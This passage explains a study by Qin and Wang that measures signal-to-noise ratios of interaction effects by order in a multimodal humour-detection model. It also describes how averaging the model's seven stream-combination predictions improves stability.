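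### Signal and noise by order in a multimodal model

Qin and Wang, who are outside the Shanghai group, measure interactions in a model that uses text, sound and video to judge whether a speaker is being humorous. The model makes seven predictions, one from each combination of these three streams, and Qin and Wang calculate interaction effects from those predictions. Each feature is an entire stream, so the highest order is 3.

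They disturbed the streams' internal features by adding noise and measured a signal-to-noise ratio for the total effect of each order. The signal is the part of the output variance that the correct labels explain, and the noise is the part that the disturbance causes. With 10% noise in all three streams, the ratio was 1,050.7 for order 1, 71.0 for order 2 and 3.7 for order 3. The ranking was the same in all 75 combinations of training run, noise level and affected streams.

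Some of this decline follows from the design. Training pushes each of the seven predictions towards the correct label. If all seven succeeded perfectly, the order totals would be 3, −3 and 1 times the label, because the pair effects would have to correct for counting the same answer three times. With equal and independent noise in the seven outputs, the noise variances of the totals would be in the proportion 3 : 15 : 7. The signal-to-noise ratio would then fall with order even though no prediction was worse than another:

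| Signal-to-noise ratio relative to order 1 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1 | 1/15 | 1/284 |
| Seven perfect predictions with equal noise | 1 | 1/5 | 1/21 |

The measured decline is steeper than predicted, especially at order 3. The three-way effect may carry little information about humour, or the noise may not fit the simple assumption, since the same disturbance affects several predictions at once. The experiment tests sensitivity to noise on known examples, not performance on new ones.

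The researchers use the finding to improve the model by averaging the seven predictions. This gives the order totals weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so each additional stream halves an effect's weight. The average had a signal-to-noise ratio 1.62 to 2.79 times that of the single prediction from all three streams. Its variance across five training runs was also 33% lower for humour and 54% and 62% lower on two sentiment data sets.

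Although less reliable, the three-stream prediction was still useful for sentiment. Leaving it out of the average increased the error on both sentiment data sets, but slightly reduced it for humour.
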